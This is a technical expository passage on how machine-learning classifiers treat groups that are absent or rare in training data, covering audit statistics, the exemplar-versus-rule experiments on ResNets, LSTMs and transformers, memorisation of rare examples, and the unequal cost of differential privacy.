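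Fairness has another meaning in work on nearest-neighbour search. Har-Peled and Mahabadi (2019), in *Near Neighbor*, give every stored example within a set distance of a new case the same chance of being returned. This treats the stored examples fairly, but it would not help a qualified applicant from group B whose nearby examples are all unqualified.

### A test set with the same gap

Developers often test a classifier on a random portion of the data held back from training. If the data contain no qualified members of group B, neither does the test set. On 400 test cases in the same proportions as the training data, accuracy is 100%, the false positive rates are equal, and the selection rate of 0% for group B matches the share of its test cases that are qualified. The true positive rate for group B is undefined (zero divided by zero) because the test set has no qualified members of that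 group.

A rule-based classifier that relies only on qualification would make the same 400 decisions. Hardt and colleagues call metrics like theirs oblivious because they depend only on the joint distribution of outcomes, groups and predictions. Such metrics cannot distinguish two classifiers that make the same decisions about everyone in the test data, and a larger test set with the same gap would not help.

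Software differs in what it reports in place of the undefined value. The average score in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) covers only subgroups with defined estimates, so a missing cell is left out without warning. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, add 2 to every cell count to avoid dividing by zero. An empty cell then has an average prediction of 0, so even a perfect classifier would show a gap of 0.99 in true positive rates on the 400 test cases. It would be safer to report that the cell is empty.

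The classifier's scores may be a warning sign of unfairness even when its decisions are not. In the worked example, unqualified members of group A have a 0.28 chance of acceptance, while unqualified members of group B have only a 0.02 chance. A learner that ignored group would give both the same score. Hardt and colleagues extend equalised odds to scores by requiring them to be independent of group among people with the same outcome. The exemplar-based learner fails this test on cells that have test cases. This is only a warning, because in real data one group's unqualified members may be closer to being qualified than another's.

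### An audit with four relevant people

A fresh sample of real applicants would include some qualified members of group B, but very few. A random sample of 200 people would contain four on average, and about 2% of such samples would contain none.

Suppose the audit includes four qualified people from group B and the classifier rejects them all. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true positive rate then runs from 0 to about 60%. Even a classifier that accepted 60% of qualified people from group B would reject all four in about one in 40 such audits. The Wilson interval, which the audit toolbox *meval* (2025) uses, runs from 0 to 49%. The usual textbook formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, because the estimated standard error is zero when all the results are the same.

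Four qualified people from group B are still enough to show that something is wrong. The same audit would include around 100 qualified members of group A, and if the classifier accepts all of them, group A's true positive rate is very probably above 96%, far above the interval for group B. But four people are too few to tell whether the classifier rejects all qualified members of group B or only half of them.

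Milder faults are much easier to miss. If the classifier rejected one in five qualified members of group B, an audit that included four of them would have a 41% chance of finding no rejections. To show that the group's true positive rate is below 10%, an auditor would need to see about 35 qualified members rejected in a row, which means drawing about 1,750 people at random.

Deliberately recruiting 35 qualified people from group B would take far less effort, if the auditor can tell who is qualified and who belongs to the group. Hardt and colleagues leave sampling error out of their analysis because, they argue, samples give very accurate estimates when groups and outcomes are reasonably well balanced, but a cell with 2% of the population does not meet that condition.

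### Small and intersecting groups

Combining attributes such as sex, age and ethnicity commonly produces subgroups with very few people. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 subgroups from six attributes that might matter in a European audit in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) warns against simply treating every intersection as a new protected group because of these small subgroups.

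Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's disparity by its share of the population, because estimates for small groups are so uncertain. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people most in need of protection. For the subgroup of 20 qualified members of group B, the classifier's accuracy is 98 percentage points below average, but multiplying that gap by their 2% share gives 0.0196, so the classifier would pass with a limit of 0.02. Finding 20 more qualified members of group B would make it fail, which gives the employer a reason not to look for them.

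*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether chance could explain a disparity. It uses a standard large-sample test when every count is at least 30 and a Bayesian calculation when any is smaller. It also works out how small a group can be before the test loses all power. If a classifier rejects 90% of the population, the test cannot detect a disadvantage, as measured by demographic parity, for a group with fewer than 35 members, even if all of them are rejected.

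The method also extends to equal opportunity, where it works well for the four applicants. Under its default assumptions, the true positive rate in group B is between 0.5% and 52%, far below the rate in group A, so the test would report a violation.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* builds on this test with a measure called significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the disparity's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. For the four rejections, the observed gap is 1 and the significant excess would be about 0.47. Such small numbers are common in the paper's experiments. One version of a standard income dataset has 228 subgroups, with an average of 20 training examples each, about five of which have the positive label.

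The argument for counting only well-supported disparities is that correcting for noise can make predictions worse. On a German credit dataset where the tests could confirm almost no violations, a version of the paper's training method that penalised every observed disparity raised the prediction loss from about 0.53 to 0.69, which is what a model would get by predicting 50% for everyone. But a real disparity in a small group can go unconfirmed, and the standard method then does little to correct it, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

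The burden of proof matters when part of a group is missing from the data. Himmelreich and colleagues replace equality between groups with a minimum level of performance that every group should reach, and describe two ways to test for it. Their "optimist" presumes a classifier is fair until the data show that some group falls short, while their "pessimist" presumes it is unfair until the data show that every group reaches the minimum.

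Suppose the minimum true positive rate is 70%. An optimistic test passes a classifier if the upper confidence limit on its rate is at least 70%, while a pessimistic test requires the lower limit to be at least 70%. With exact confidence limits, a classifier that rejects all four qualified people in a cell would fail both tests. One that accepts all four would pass the optimistic test, but it would need nine acceptances out of nine to pass the pessimistic one. If the cell is empty, the classifier passes the optimistic test and fails the pessimistic one. The pessimistic test seems clearly better for a missing cell, although it would also block many classifiers that have nothing wrong with them.

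### Fairness on the training data and on new data

A classifier whose training objective includes a fairness metric may satisfy that metric on its training data but not on new people. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured this in *FIFA* with a neural network trained on the CelebA photographs. The gap between training and test results was more than ten times larger for equalised odds than for classification error.

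This is partly because the cells differ in size. Average error depends mostly on the large cells, while equalised odds gives the 1% of images that show blond men as much weight as the 14% that show blond women. A network that memorises its training images satisfies equalised odds perfectly on those images, however badly it classifies new images of blond men.

In a further experiment with a larger network, Deng and colleagues set the permitted violation of equalised odds at 1% during training. The violation on test images was 20%, which differed from the training figure by almost 14 points. The error rate averaged over the two hair colours differed by only 0.15 points between training and test. Their own method, FIFA, makes the network separate rare cells from the decision boundary by a wider margin. It reduced the test violation to under 3% but raised the average error from 7.7% to 10.7%.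 They chose the settings for each method by its test results, so all these figures are probably somewhat too favourable.

Laakom and colleagues explain the gap theoretically by proving an upper limit on how much a fairness metric can worsen between training and new data. The limit depends on the sizes of the groups for demographic parity, and on the size of the smallest cell for equalised odds. In their experiments on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, some fairness methods doubled the gap compared with ordinary training. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) reaches a related result, that the training figure for demographic parity is reliable only if the classifier does not depend too closely on its particular training data and no group's share shrinks towards zero.

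Based on the theory, Laakom and colleagues proposed a simple remedy of drawing half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 training examples, this cut one method's demographic parity gap between men and women from 0.026 to 0.003, but another's only from 0.136 to 0.126.

However, balancing groups can do harm when a cell is missing, because the extra examples all come from the group's other cell. In the milder version of the worked example, where a difference in group matters no more than a difference in qualification, balancing would lower a qualified group B applicant's chance of acceptance from 0.63 to 0.38, so a classifier that had accepted her would reject her.

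## Experiments that withhold one combination of group and label

Dasgupta and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of the learner from that of the data. They trained the same kind of learner from scratch on each of three training sets, all missing the same combination of group and label, then tested it on that combination.

### Three training sets and one test

With 400 job applicants, and qualified members of group B as the missing cell, the three sets look like this:

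| Condition | Qualified, A | Unqualified, A | Unqualified, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Zero-shot | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Partial exposure | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The sets are all the same size, and half the examples in each are labelled qualified, so a difference between conditions can't come from the total amount of data or from one label being more common.

The cue-conflict set, in which qualification and group predict the label equally well, measures the learner's preference for one feature over the other. Dasgupta and colleagues call this preference feature-level bias (FLB):

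FLB = accuracy on the missing cell after cue-conflict training − 0.5

It runs from −0.5, for a learner that always follows the distractor, to +0.5, for one that always follows the discriminant. The other two conditions give the exemplar-versus-rule propensity:

EvR = accuracy on the missing cell after zero-shot training − accuracy on it after partial exposure

Zero-shot accuracy is the baseline, measuring whether the learner has learned the discriminant and can apply it to a group absent from its training data. A rule-based learner is equally accurate in both conditions and has an EvR of zero.

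Both measures count correct decisions, so they miss changes in probability that don't change the decision. In the worked example with a = b = 0.2, partial exposure lowers a qualified group B applicant's chance of acceptance but leaves it above one half, so a classifier that picks the more likely label would have an EvR of 0. With b = 0.05, it would reject her after partial exposure, and its EvR would be 1. Real people in a cell differ, so measured values usually fall between 0 and 1.

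The generalised context model also predicts that the two measures are related. After cue-conflict training, her chance is b/(a + b), which falls below one half when a difference in group matters more than a difference in qualification. With the data in the table, she fails after partial exposure only if b is even lower.

### Points in a plane

Dasgupta and colleagues first tried the test on learners whose behaviour they already understood. Each case was a point in a plane, with the discriminant on one axis and the distractor on the other. The four cells were round clusters centred 3 units from zero on each axis, with a standard deviation of 1, so they hardly overlapped. The two features were equally easy to learn, which ruled out feature-level bias.

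Logistic regression, which separates the labels with a straight line, had an EvR of zero. When Dasgupta and colleagues added a third input, the product of the two features, the model could represent exact combinations such as "qualified and A", and its EvR rose. A penalty on large weights reduced the EvR, and a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero eliminated it.

Gaussian processes, a family of kernel methods that predict from similarity to the training points, had a high EvR, which rose as the lengthscale, the distance over which similarity fades, got shorter. The kernel machine described earlier explains why. It gives the missing cell a score of b − a + ab. Neighbouring clouds are equally far apart here, so a = b and the score is a². If we treat each cloud as a single point, the score is 0.57 with a lengthscale of 8 and 0.26 with a lengthscale of 5.2, the value that best fitted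 the data. With a lengthscale of 2, the score is about 0.0001, which is so small that noise determines the label.

Small neural networks had EvRs between those of logistic regression and the Gaussian processes. A network with 16 hidden units had a higher EvR than one with two, but arranging the 16 units in four layers instead of one made little difference.

### A word in a film review

The next test used reviews from the Internet Movie Database. The discriminant was whether a review was positive or negative, and the distractor was whether it contained the word "film", which appears in about half of the reviews and equally often under both labels. In a set of CVs, the name of a women's sports team might be a similar distractor. Dasgupta and colleagues trained small LSTMs, which are networks that read text one word at a time, and kept only those with at least 80% accuracy on validation data.

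On the missing combination of sentiment and "film", the network's accuracy was 84% when it had never seen the word in training (zero-shot). Accuracy was 30.1% when it had seen the word under only one label (partial exposure), which gives an EvR of 0.54.

Exemplar-based generalisation explains only part of the drop. A learner that weighed sentiment and "film" equally would score about 50% after partial exposure, but this network scored lower, so another factor must have contributed. Its accuracy after cue-conflict training was only 19.7%, which gives a feature-level bias of −0.3. The network relied more on the word "film", which is much easier to detect than the tone of a review. It still used sentiment to some extent, because following the word every time would have scored 0%.

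### Faces

The tests on CelebA most closely resemble the problem of demographic groups. Dasgupta and colleagues used six pairs of the dataset's yes-or-no attributes, such as "wearing lipstick" as the label with "mouth open" as the distractor. They trained ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, with 10, 18 or 34 layers and six different widths, and ran each version 30 times. They dropped runs with less than 75% accuracy on validation images from the attribute combinations used in training.

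Feature-level bias varied widely between pairs. For example, the networks learned sex more easily than high cheekbones, but found lipstick and an open mouth about equally easy. EvR also varied, but it was never clearly below zero. Dasgupta and colleagues plotted EvR against feature-level bias on a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The straight line they fitted was above zero where neither feature was easier to learn, so some of the loss from partial exposure remains after allowing for feature-level bias.

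Network size did not affect EvR. Earlier work had found that larger networks are more sensitive to spurious correlations, so this is one sign that EvR measures something else. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that any network able to learn such complex features already has enough capacity to show the effect.

#### Blond men

Because blond men are so rare in CelebA, the dataset comes close to partial exposure without any help from an experimenter. Dasgupta and colleagues made the cell empty and tested the smallest ResNet on blond men in two tasks:

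| Task | Training without the distractor | Accuracy | Training with partial exposure | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the hair blond? | no men | 68.16% | non-blond men only | 49.78% | 18.4 points |
| Is the person male? | no blond people | 75.12% | blond women only | 60.22% | 14.9 points |

In the first task, networks trained only on images of women recognised blond hair on about two in three blond men. Networks also trained on images of non-blond men did no better than chance. Every added image was correctly labelled and fitted the rule that hair colour decides the answer. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that the boundary learned from women alone (the zero-shot condition) would already have classified the added images correctly, so fitting them did not require a different boundary.

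The 95% intervals are ±3.34 and ±3.76 points in the first task and ±3.09 and ±7.27 in the second, and they do not overlap in either task. CelebA's official test set has only 180 blond men, according to the counts in *ExMap* (2024). Among 180 men, the difference in the first task comes to about 33 men.

Most of the 30 face networks must have been right about some blond men and wrong about others. If they had split evenly between getting nearly all blond men right and getting nearly all of them wrong, the average would still have been near 50%, but the interval would have been about ±18 points, far wider than the actual ±3.76. A similar split does occur in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), where 79 transformers learned to turn statements into questions. All were perfect on familiar kinds of sentence, but on new kinds one cluster moved the correct verb to the front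 and another moved whichever verb came first.

Even 68% is a poor result for a two-way choice, but it is higher than the result in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), where a network given ordinary training on the whole of CelebA classified only 45% of blond men correctly. The comparison is loose, since the networks and the mix of labels differed. Half of the training images in the experiment by Dasgupta and colleagues showed blond people, compared with 15% in the full dataset, so a classifier trained on the full dataset is more likely to predict "not blond".

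### The same correlation with every cell filled

Partial exposure creates a spurious correlation between label and group, which zero-shot training does not. EvR might therefore be nothing more than sensitivity to spurious correlation. To test this, Dasgupta and colleagues built training sets that had the same correlation but included every combination of group and label.

Let p be the share of unqualified applicants who belong to group B, q the share of qualified applicants who do, and m the average of p and q. The correlation is then

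ρ = (p − q) / (2√(m(1 − m)))

The two sets of 400 applicants compared earlier both have ρ = 0.58. The set with a missing cell is partial exposure (p = 0.5, q = 0), and the set with every cell filled is the control (p = 0.825, q = 0.25). The face networks did better on the control, where their accuracy on the test cell was close to its zero-shot level across the feature pairs. Their mistakes therefore did not depend only on the strength of the correlation.

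The second set contains examples of the cell used in the test, so the comparison is unfair and the control does not test extrapolation. The control is meant to show that the correlation coefficient leaves out something important, and it does. In the plane, accuracy recovered sharply across a series of sets with the same correlation, in which the cell made up 1% and then 10% of its class.

The control also helps answer a harder objection, that a learner may have good statistical reasons to use group membership. When the evidence of qualification is faint, group membership is useful in the partial-exposure data because everyone from group B is unqualified. A learner can exploit this without exemplars. The table below shows how accurately linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that draws a straight boundary, classifies the missing cell with unlimited training data. "Clear evidence"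 places the clouds 3 units from zero, as in the plane experiment, and "faint evidence" places them 0.5 units from zero.

| Training data | Clear evidence | Faint evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 99.9% | 69% |
| Partial exposure | 99.5% | 56% |
| Same correlation, every cell filled | 99.7% | 60% |

With faint evidence, this straight-line classifier has an EvR of 0.13, close to the 0.15 and 0.18 in the tests on blond men. An EvR above zero therefore shows only that a learner uses a feature it did not need, which is how Dasgupta and colleagues define the exemplar end of the scale. It does not prove that the learner compares new cases with stored examples.

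But the straight-line classifier would also lose about nine points when every cell is filled, while the face networks lost almost nothing, so faint evidence alone can't explain the pattern. The 18-point difference, the one closest to a fairness problem, has no matching control, because the six pairs in the control include the task of recognising men, with blond hair as the distractor, but not the task of recognising blond hair.

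### Objections to the face experiments

Photo attributes are a weak proxy for demographic groups. In four of the six pairs, the network had to predict sex, and the distractor was an attribute such as arched eyebrows. Sex was the distractor in only one pair, where the label was "mouth open", and in the hair-colour task. Both use photos of celebrities, and paid annotators labelled the attributes. If the annotators applied "blond" a little differently to men's hair than to women's, some of the errors in the zero-shot condition come from inconsistent labels.

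Cell sizes also change between conditions. Because the total stays fixed, partial exposure replaces half of the non-blond women in the training data with non-blond men. This leaves fewer images that show how blond and non-blond hair differ in people of the same sex, which may explain some of the drop.

A cleaner design might not shrink the effect, though. Suppose we keep all 400 applicants from the zero-shot set and add 100 unqualified members of group B. In the generalised context model with a = b = 0.2, a qualified applicant from group B then has a 0.59 chance of acceptance, compared with 0.63 when the same 100 people replace others. With an exemplar-based learner, adding these people would therefore lower her chance more than swapping them in, but the opposite could be true for other learners.

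The 75% cut-off was meant to ensure that every network had learned a meaningful boundary, but it may not do so after partial exposure. It works in the zero-shot condition because everyone is the same sex, so only hair colour can raise accuracy above 50%. After partial exposure, a network that labels every woman blond and every man non-blond correctly classifies exactly 75% of images with the training mix. A network could therefore pass the cut-off, or come very close, having learned almost nothing about hair. Any such networks would lower accuracy after partial exposure and inflate EvR.

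The equal-correlation control suggests that few networks passed the filter by relying on the distractor alone. In that data, the distractor (sex, for example) gives the right label for 79% of images, so networks that relied only on it would have passed the filter there too. They would also have failed on the test cell, but accuracy on that cell stayed high. A higher cut-off in the partial-exposure condition would settle the question.

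### Examples in the weights and examples in the prompt

Dasgupta and colleagues stated the result without qualification in the slides for their conference talk: "Machine learning systems are feature-biased and exemplar-based!" Later that year, a new team that included Dasgupta found a large exception.

The team studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer can learn from examples through training, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. It can also learn from labelled examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. An employer could use past applicants as training data or include them in a prompt.

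Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, compared the two routes with the partial-exposure test. Each artificial case consisted of two strings of 32 numbers, one for each feature, so that neither feature was easier than the other. To test generalisation from weights, they trained a 12-layer transformer on cases with fixed labels and put nothing useful in the prompt. The network followed the rule every time on the missing combination.

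To test prompts, the researchers first trained the network on sequences with randomly changing labels, so that it could find the answer only from the 12 labelled examples in the sequence. Either kind of generalisation would have worked in this training. When they then gave it prompts with one combination missing, the network split its answers evenly between the label that matched on the discriminant and the label that matched on the distractor. The prompts also included a third label to check that an even split was not just guessing, and the network did not choose it.

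In the face experiments, Chan and colleagues normally repeated one combination of group and label to keep the labels balanced. They got the same pattern of results without the repetition, which addresses one objection to the experiments.

Language models gave a less extreme result. Chan and colleagues wrote prompts that assigned nonsense words to coloured shapes, left out one combination of colour and shape, and asked for the label for the missing combination. A model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) was partly rule-based. A 7-billion-parameter model was less so, and a 1-billion-parameter model behaved almost exactly like a pure exemplar-based learner.

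Here, "partly rule-based" means that a model followed the correct feature more often after partial exposure than in the cue-conflict condition, where nothing in the prompt favours either feature. Chan and colleagues measured this difference instead of calculating EvR. The choice of baseline affects the conclusion. In the film-review test, the LSTM would also count as slightly rule-based by this measure, because its accuracy was 10 points higher after partial exposure than after cue-conflict training, even though it was 54 points lower than after zero-shot training.

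### Why did the ResNets and transformers disagree?

Both the ResNets and the small transformer learned from training data through their weights, but the ResNets made many errors on the withheld combination of group and label, and the transformer made none. Neither paper trained both types of network on both types of data, so we can't tell what caused the difference.

Architecture is probably not the main reason image classifiers fail on combinations missing from their training data. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers on pictures with some combinations left out, such as certain digits in certain colours. A vision transformer generalised to the missing combinations no better than a ResNet did.

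The clarity of the features seems a better explanation. Chan and colleagues gave the transformer two separate strings of numbers, while a ResNet has to extract hair colour and sex from the same pixels. Clarity also mattered in the straight-line calculation above, where EvR was almost zero for clear evidence and 0.13 for faint evidence. But it is not the whole explanation, because small neural networks in the plane also had clear, separate features and their EvR was above zero.

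Uselis and colleagues also trained a ResNet on two thirds of the possible combinations of features, with three values for each feature. It was nearly perfect on familiar combinations but much worse on new ones, where its accuracy at recognising digits was about 78 points lower. In every dataset, though, accuracy on at least one feature fell by only 3 to 17 points, which fits the idea that networks find some features much easier to learn than others. Training on four times as many images of the same combinations left most of the gap, but adding more combinations closed it. When the training data included over three quarters of the combinations, accuracy on the rest passed 90% on most datasets.

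If anything, those results are optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each network by its score on the test combinations. They also had no zero-shot condition, so their figures can't be converted to EvR. For data on people, the finding suggests that collecting more records from the three combinations of group and label already covered will do little to improve performance on the fourth, but records that weaken the link between group and label in other ways might help.

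*Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) reports another transformer experiment, which reversed both of the small-network results from Chan and colleagues. Each of 25 pairings of a colour and an animal stood for a place on a grid, with the colour determining one coordinate and the animal the other. A transformer that learned nine pairings by adjusting its weights failed on the other 16. After practice on many related tasks, the same kind of network could work out the new pairings from nine examples in the prompt. The language models GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could also do this, without special practice.

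The two papers' results are easier to reconcile for learning from prompts than for learning in weights. Russin and colleagues used practice tasks with a rule-like structure. When Chan and colleagues also trained their transformer on prompts where only the rule gave the right answer, it became fully rule-based in context. How a network uses examples in a prompt therefore depends on what its earlier training rewarded. For learning in weights, Russin and colleagues trained on only 36% of the combinations, while the partial-exposure test included three out of four. Results from Uselis and colleagues suggest that training on a smaller share of combinations makes the task much harder.

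### Do trained language models store rules or examples?

For at least some tasks, evidence suggests that individual training examples influence how language models apply what they learned in training, so weights do not always produce rules. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied how GPT-J turns invented adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". They fitted a rule-based model and the generalised context model to the same text GPT-J had learned from, and compared how well each predicted GPT-J's choices.

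For adjectives ending in "-able" or "-ish", where English is regular, the two models matched GPT-J equally well. For "-ous", where English varies, the generalised context model matched 70% of GPT-J's choices and the best rule-based version matched 66%.

That difference is statistically significant, but a similar one for "-ive" is not. The best-performing version of the generalised context model counts every occurrence of a word, so common words influence it more than rare ones. For example, GPT-J preferred "pepulativeness" to "pepulativity", in line with the very frequent "manipulativeness". A classifier that generalised in the same way would give most weight to the kinds of people who appear most often in its data.

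Deleting examples is another way to find out whether a model depends on them. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) fine-tuned language models on arithmetic and similar problems, with or without the cases most similar to the test questions. Accuracy fell when those cases were missing, which would not happen to a model that had learned the rule.

Other experiments suggest that models generalise by rules. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) followed GPT-2 small, an early language model, through training and found that behaviour typical of a whole class of words appeared before behaviour specific to single words, the reverse of what a pure exemplar account predicts. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports that small transformers can learn an entry of a logical rule that never appeared directly in their training data. But a network that can learn a rule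 may not do so from lopsided data.

### Which models follow the rule in a prompt?

The closest successor to the prompt experiment suggests that model size matters less than the 2022 results implied. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave 17 language models prompts that defined word endings for two features, such as size and number. The models saw three of the four combinations on made-up words and had to produce the fourth. A model could answer correctly by combining the two definitions, or wrongly by copying the ending from the closest example.

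Six models strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Pythia-12B copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) had already found that the make-up of the training text and the method of supervision explained more of the variation between models than size did. In its grammar tasks, models trained on code generalised better.

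The same model can also change during training. Yang and colleagues found that the closest example at first had the most influence on OLMo-2-7B's answers. The feature value named in the question became the strongest influence somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens (pieces of text), but the model did not choose the correct answer more often than chance until about 1.5 trillion.

The change may not be permanent. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo3-32B subtraction problems after examples whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3. The model solved 81% of the problems at one point in training, none slightly later, and 82% slightly after that, while its scores on standard tests hardly changed. A single measurement of whether a model relies on exemplars or rules may therefore be a poor predictor of what the next version of the same model will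 do.

More recent models still mix the two strategies. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash, on text games where a guardian's class and role determine which weapon defeats it. In several games, success rose until the demonstrations contained enough information to identify the rule and then levelled off, as expected if the models had worked out the rule. In one game with a conditional rule, success instead followed the odds of finding the right weapon by picking among those already seen. The seven human participants did better on average than any model, especially at stating the rule.

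Training can push a model towards the rule, but perhaps only for the task it was trained on. Yang and colleagues took a model that usually copied and trained it further on a mix containing 3% synthetic documents, which defined word endings and then used them. The model soon stopped copying and learned to write the missing form. This happened whether or not the documents included practice on missing combinations, as long as the model had to work out answers from the definitions. In larger models, similar training produced no reliable improvement on other tests of combining familiar parts. A model that has learned to combine word endings may still treat a qualified applicant from group B like the unqualified ones it has seen.

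## Whether memorising rare examples helps small groups

Despite the problems described so far, relying on examples let the classifier in the worked example recover once the data included twelve qualified applicants from group B. A learner that dismissed those twelve as exceptions to its rule would have kept rejecting similar applicants. The case for memorising rare examples is that, for some people, the few training examples that resemble them may be the only useful evidence in the data.

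### The long-tail argument

Neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, including outliers and mislabelled examples. Many of the most accurate classifiers do this, although standard theory treats it as overfitting. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why this close fit might be necessary.

Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed in different settings. A few subpopulations are common and a long tail of others is rare, so many appear in the training data exactly once. Feldman also assumes that a learner often can't predict a subpopulation's label until it has seen an example from it, so when a subpopulation appears only once, the learner has to rely on that one example.

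Memorising a subpopulation's only training example helps if more members of that subpopulation appear later. With n training examples, this is likely enough to matter when the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the population, but not when it is far rarer. A single example isn't enough to determine how common its subpopulation is, so a learner can't reliably keep the useful examples without also memorising useless ones.

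In one of Feldman's illustrations, a learner has 10,000 training examples. Half the population belongs to 5,000 small subpopulations, each with a share of 1 in 10,000, and the other half is so varied that hardly anyone in it resembles anyone else. Each small subpopulation has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once in the training data, which gives about 1,840 useful single examples alongside 5,000 useless ones. Only 27% of the single examples are worth remembering, but a learner that ignores them all has to guess the label for 18.4% of future cases. If there are two equally likely labels, this adds 9.2 percentage points to its error. Also remembering the 5,000 useless examples does no harm.

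The general result is a lower limit on the extra error, compared with the best possible learner:

extra error ≥ λ × τ × (number of single examples that the classifier gets wrong)

Here τ is the expected population share of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once in training. It is 0.27/10,000 in the illustration. Feldman also calculates the added error from not memorising for a standard long-tailed distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With two labels, 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, a classifier that only guesses the labels of training examples that are alone in their subpopulation has an error 4 percentage points above the optimum of 8.5%. The added error is negligible if no subpopulation has a share near 1/n.

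The factor λ, which Feldman calls coupling, is needed because real cases never repeat exactly. It measures how far the prediction for a training example carries over to the rest of its subpopulation. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, λ is 1 if everyone is closer to all members of their own subpopulation than to anyone outside it. An exemplar-based learner provides high coupling, so the theorem supports the use of exemplars as well as memorisation.

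By the same argument, fitting a single example remains the best policy even when its label might be wrong, as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. This can be unfair. If a prejudiced manager rejected the only past applicant with a certain background, the best policy on average is still to reject everyone like her. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) states that memorising can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong, and describes it as unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

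### Testing the influence of single examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They defined the memorisation of a training example as the difference it makes to the network's accuracy on that same example:

memorisation = P(correct label when trained with it) − P(correct label when trained without it)

The influence of a training example on a test image is the same difference, measured on the test image. Leaving out each example in turn would take millions of training runs, so the researchers instead trained thousands of networks on random 70% samples of the data and compared the networks that had seen a given example with those that had not.

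They then looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they found 1,641 such pairs, covering 2.9% of the test images. Most of these test images depended on a single training image. In CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the pairs covered 8.9% of the test images. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of this loss came from the affected test images, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

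This is good evidence that networks can use single examples as the theory requires. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the largest influences, above 40 points, almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together. Feldman and Zhang regard these as artefacts of how the datasets were collected. More than 80% of the influences were smaller than this, and those pairs usually contained similar images that did not come from the same set. Handwritten digits, which vary little and have many examples per class, produced only 35 pairs.

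None of these tests involved demographic groups. Feldman and Zhang infer that if accuracy on rare subpopulations depends on memorising, anything that limits memorising should hurt underrepresented groups most.

### The unequal cost of privacy

Differential privacy provides a way to check this inference, because it limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. For any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set of possible results, it requires

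P(result from one dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result from the other) + δ

where smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. Feldman calculated what a limit on memorisation would cost two groups with the same mix of 5,000 subpopulations and ten possible labels. When no example could raise the chance of its own label by more than 50 points, error rose by about 1.5 points in a group with 50,000 training examples and 3.5 points in a group with 10,000.

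Experiments showed a gap in the same direction. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a network to classify faces by gender, using 29,500 images of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Differentially private training lowered accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. It also lowered accuracy more on tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of 61,000 training examples, than on tweets in standard American English. The rare group was evenly split between the labels in both datasets, so no combination of group and label was missing.

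They traced the cause using handwritten digits, after cutting the number of training examples of the digit 8 to 500:

| Training | Accuracy on "8" (rare) | Accuracy on "2" (common) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Private | 77% | 98% |

Private training caps each example's gradient, which is the change that example would make to the network, and then adds random noise. The rare digit, 8, started with average gradients about four times as large as those of common digits, so the cap reduced them most. Each batch of 256 images also contained only two or three 8s, so their combined gradient was small relative to the noise. The cap alone lowered accuracy on the 8s to 93%, and the noise caused the rest of the drop.

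These results are consistent with the long-tail argument, but they don't isolate the effect of memorisation. The class of 8s was small, but it still had 500 examples, far more than one. Feldman's theorem limits memorisation to e^ε − 1 + δ, which is about 500 at the digit experiment's ε of 6.23. Memorisation can't exceed 1 anyway, so the privacy guarantee placed no real limit on it, and the damage came from how the training method achieved that guarantee. Class size wasn't the only factor either, since the private model in a test on wildlife photographs classified reptiles well even though they were relatively rare.

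Giving up privacy to protect accuracy has its own drawback for small groups. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite earlier work which found that attacks exploiting leaks of training data disproportionately affect underrepresented groups.

### When one rule is wrong for a group

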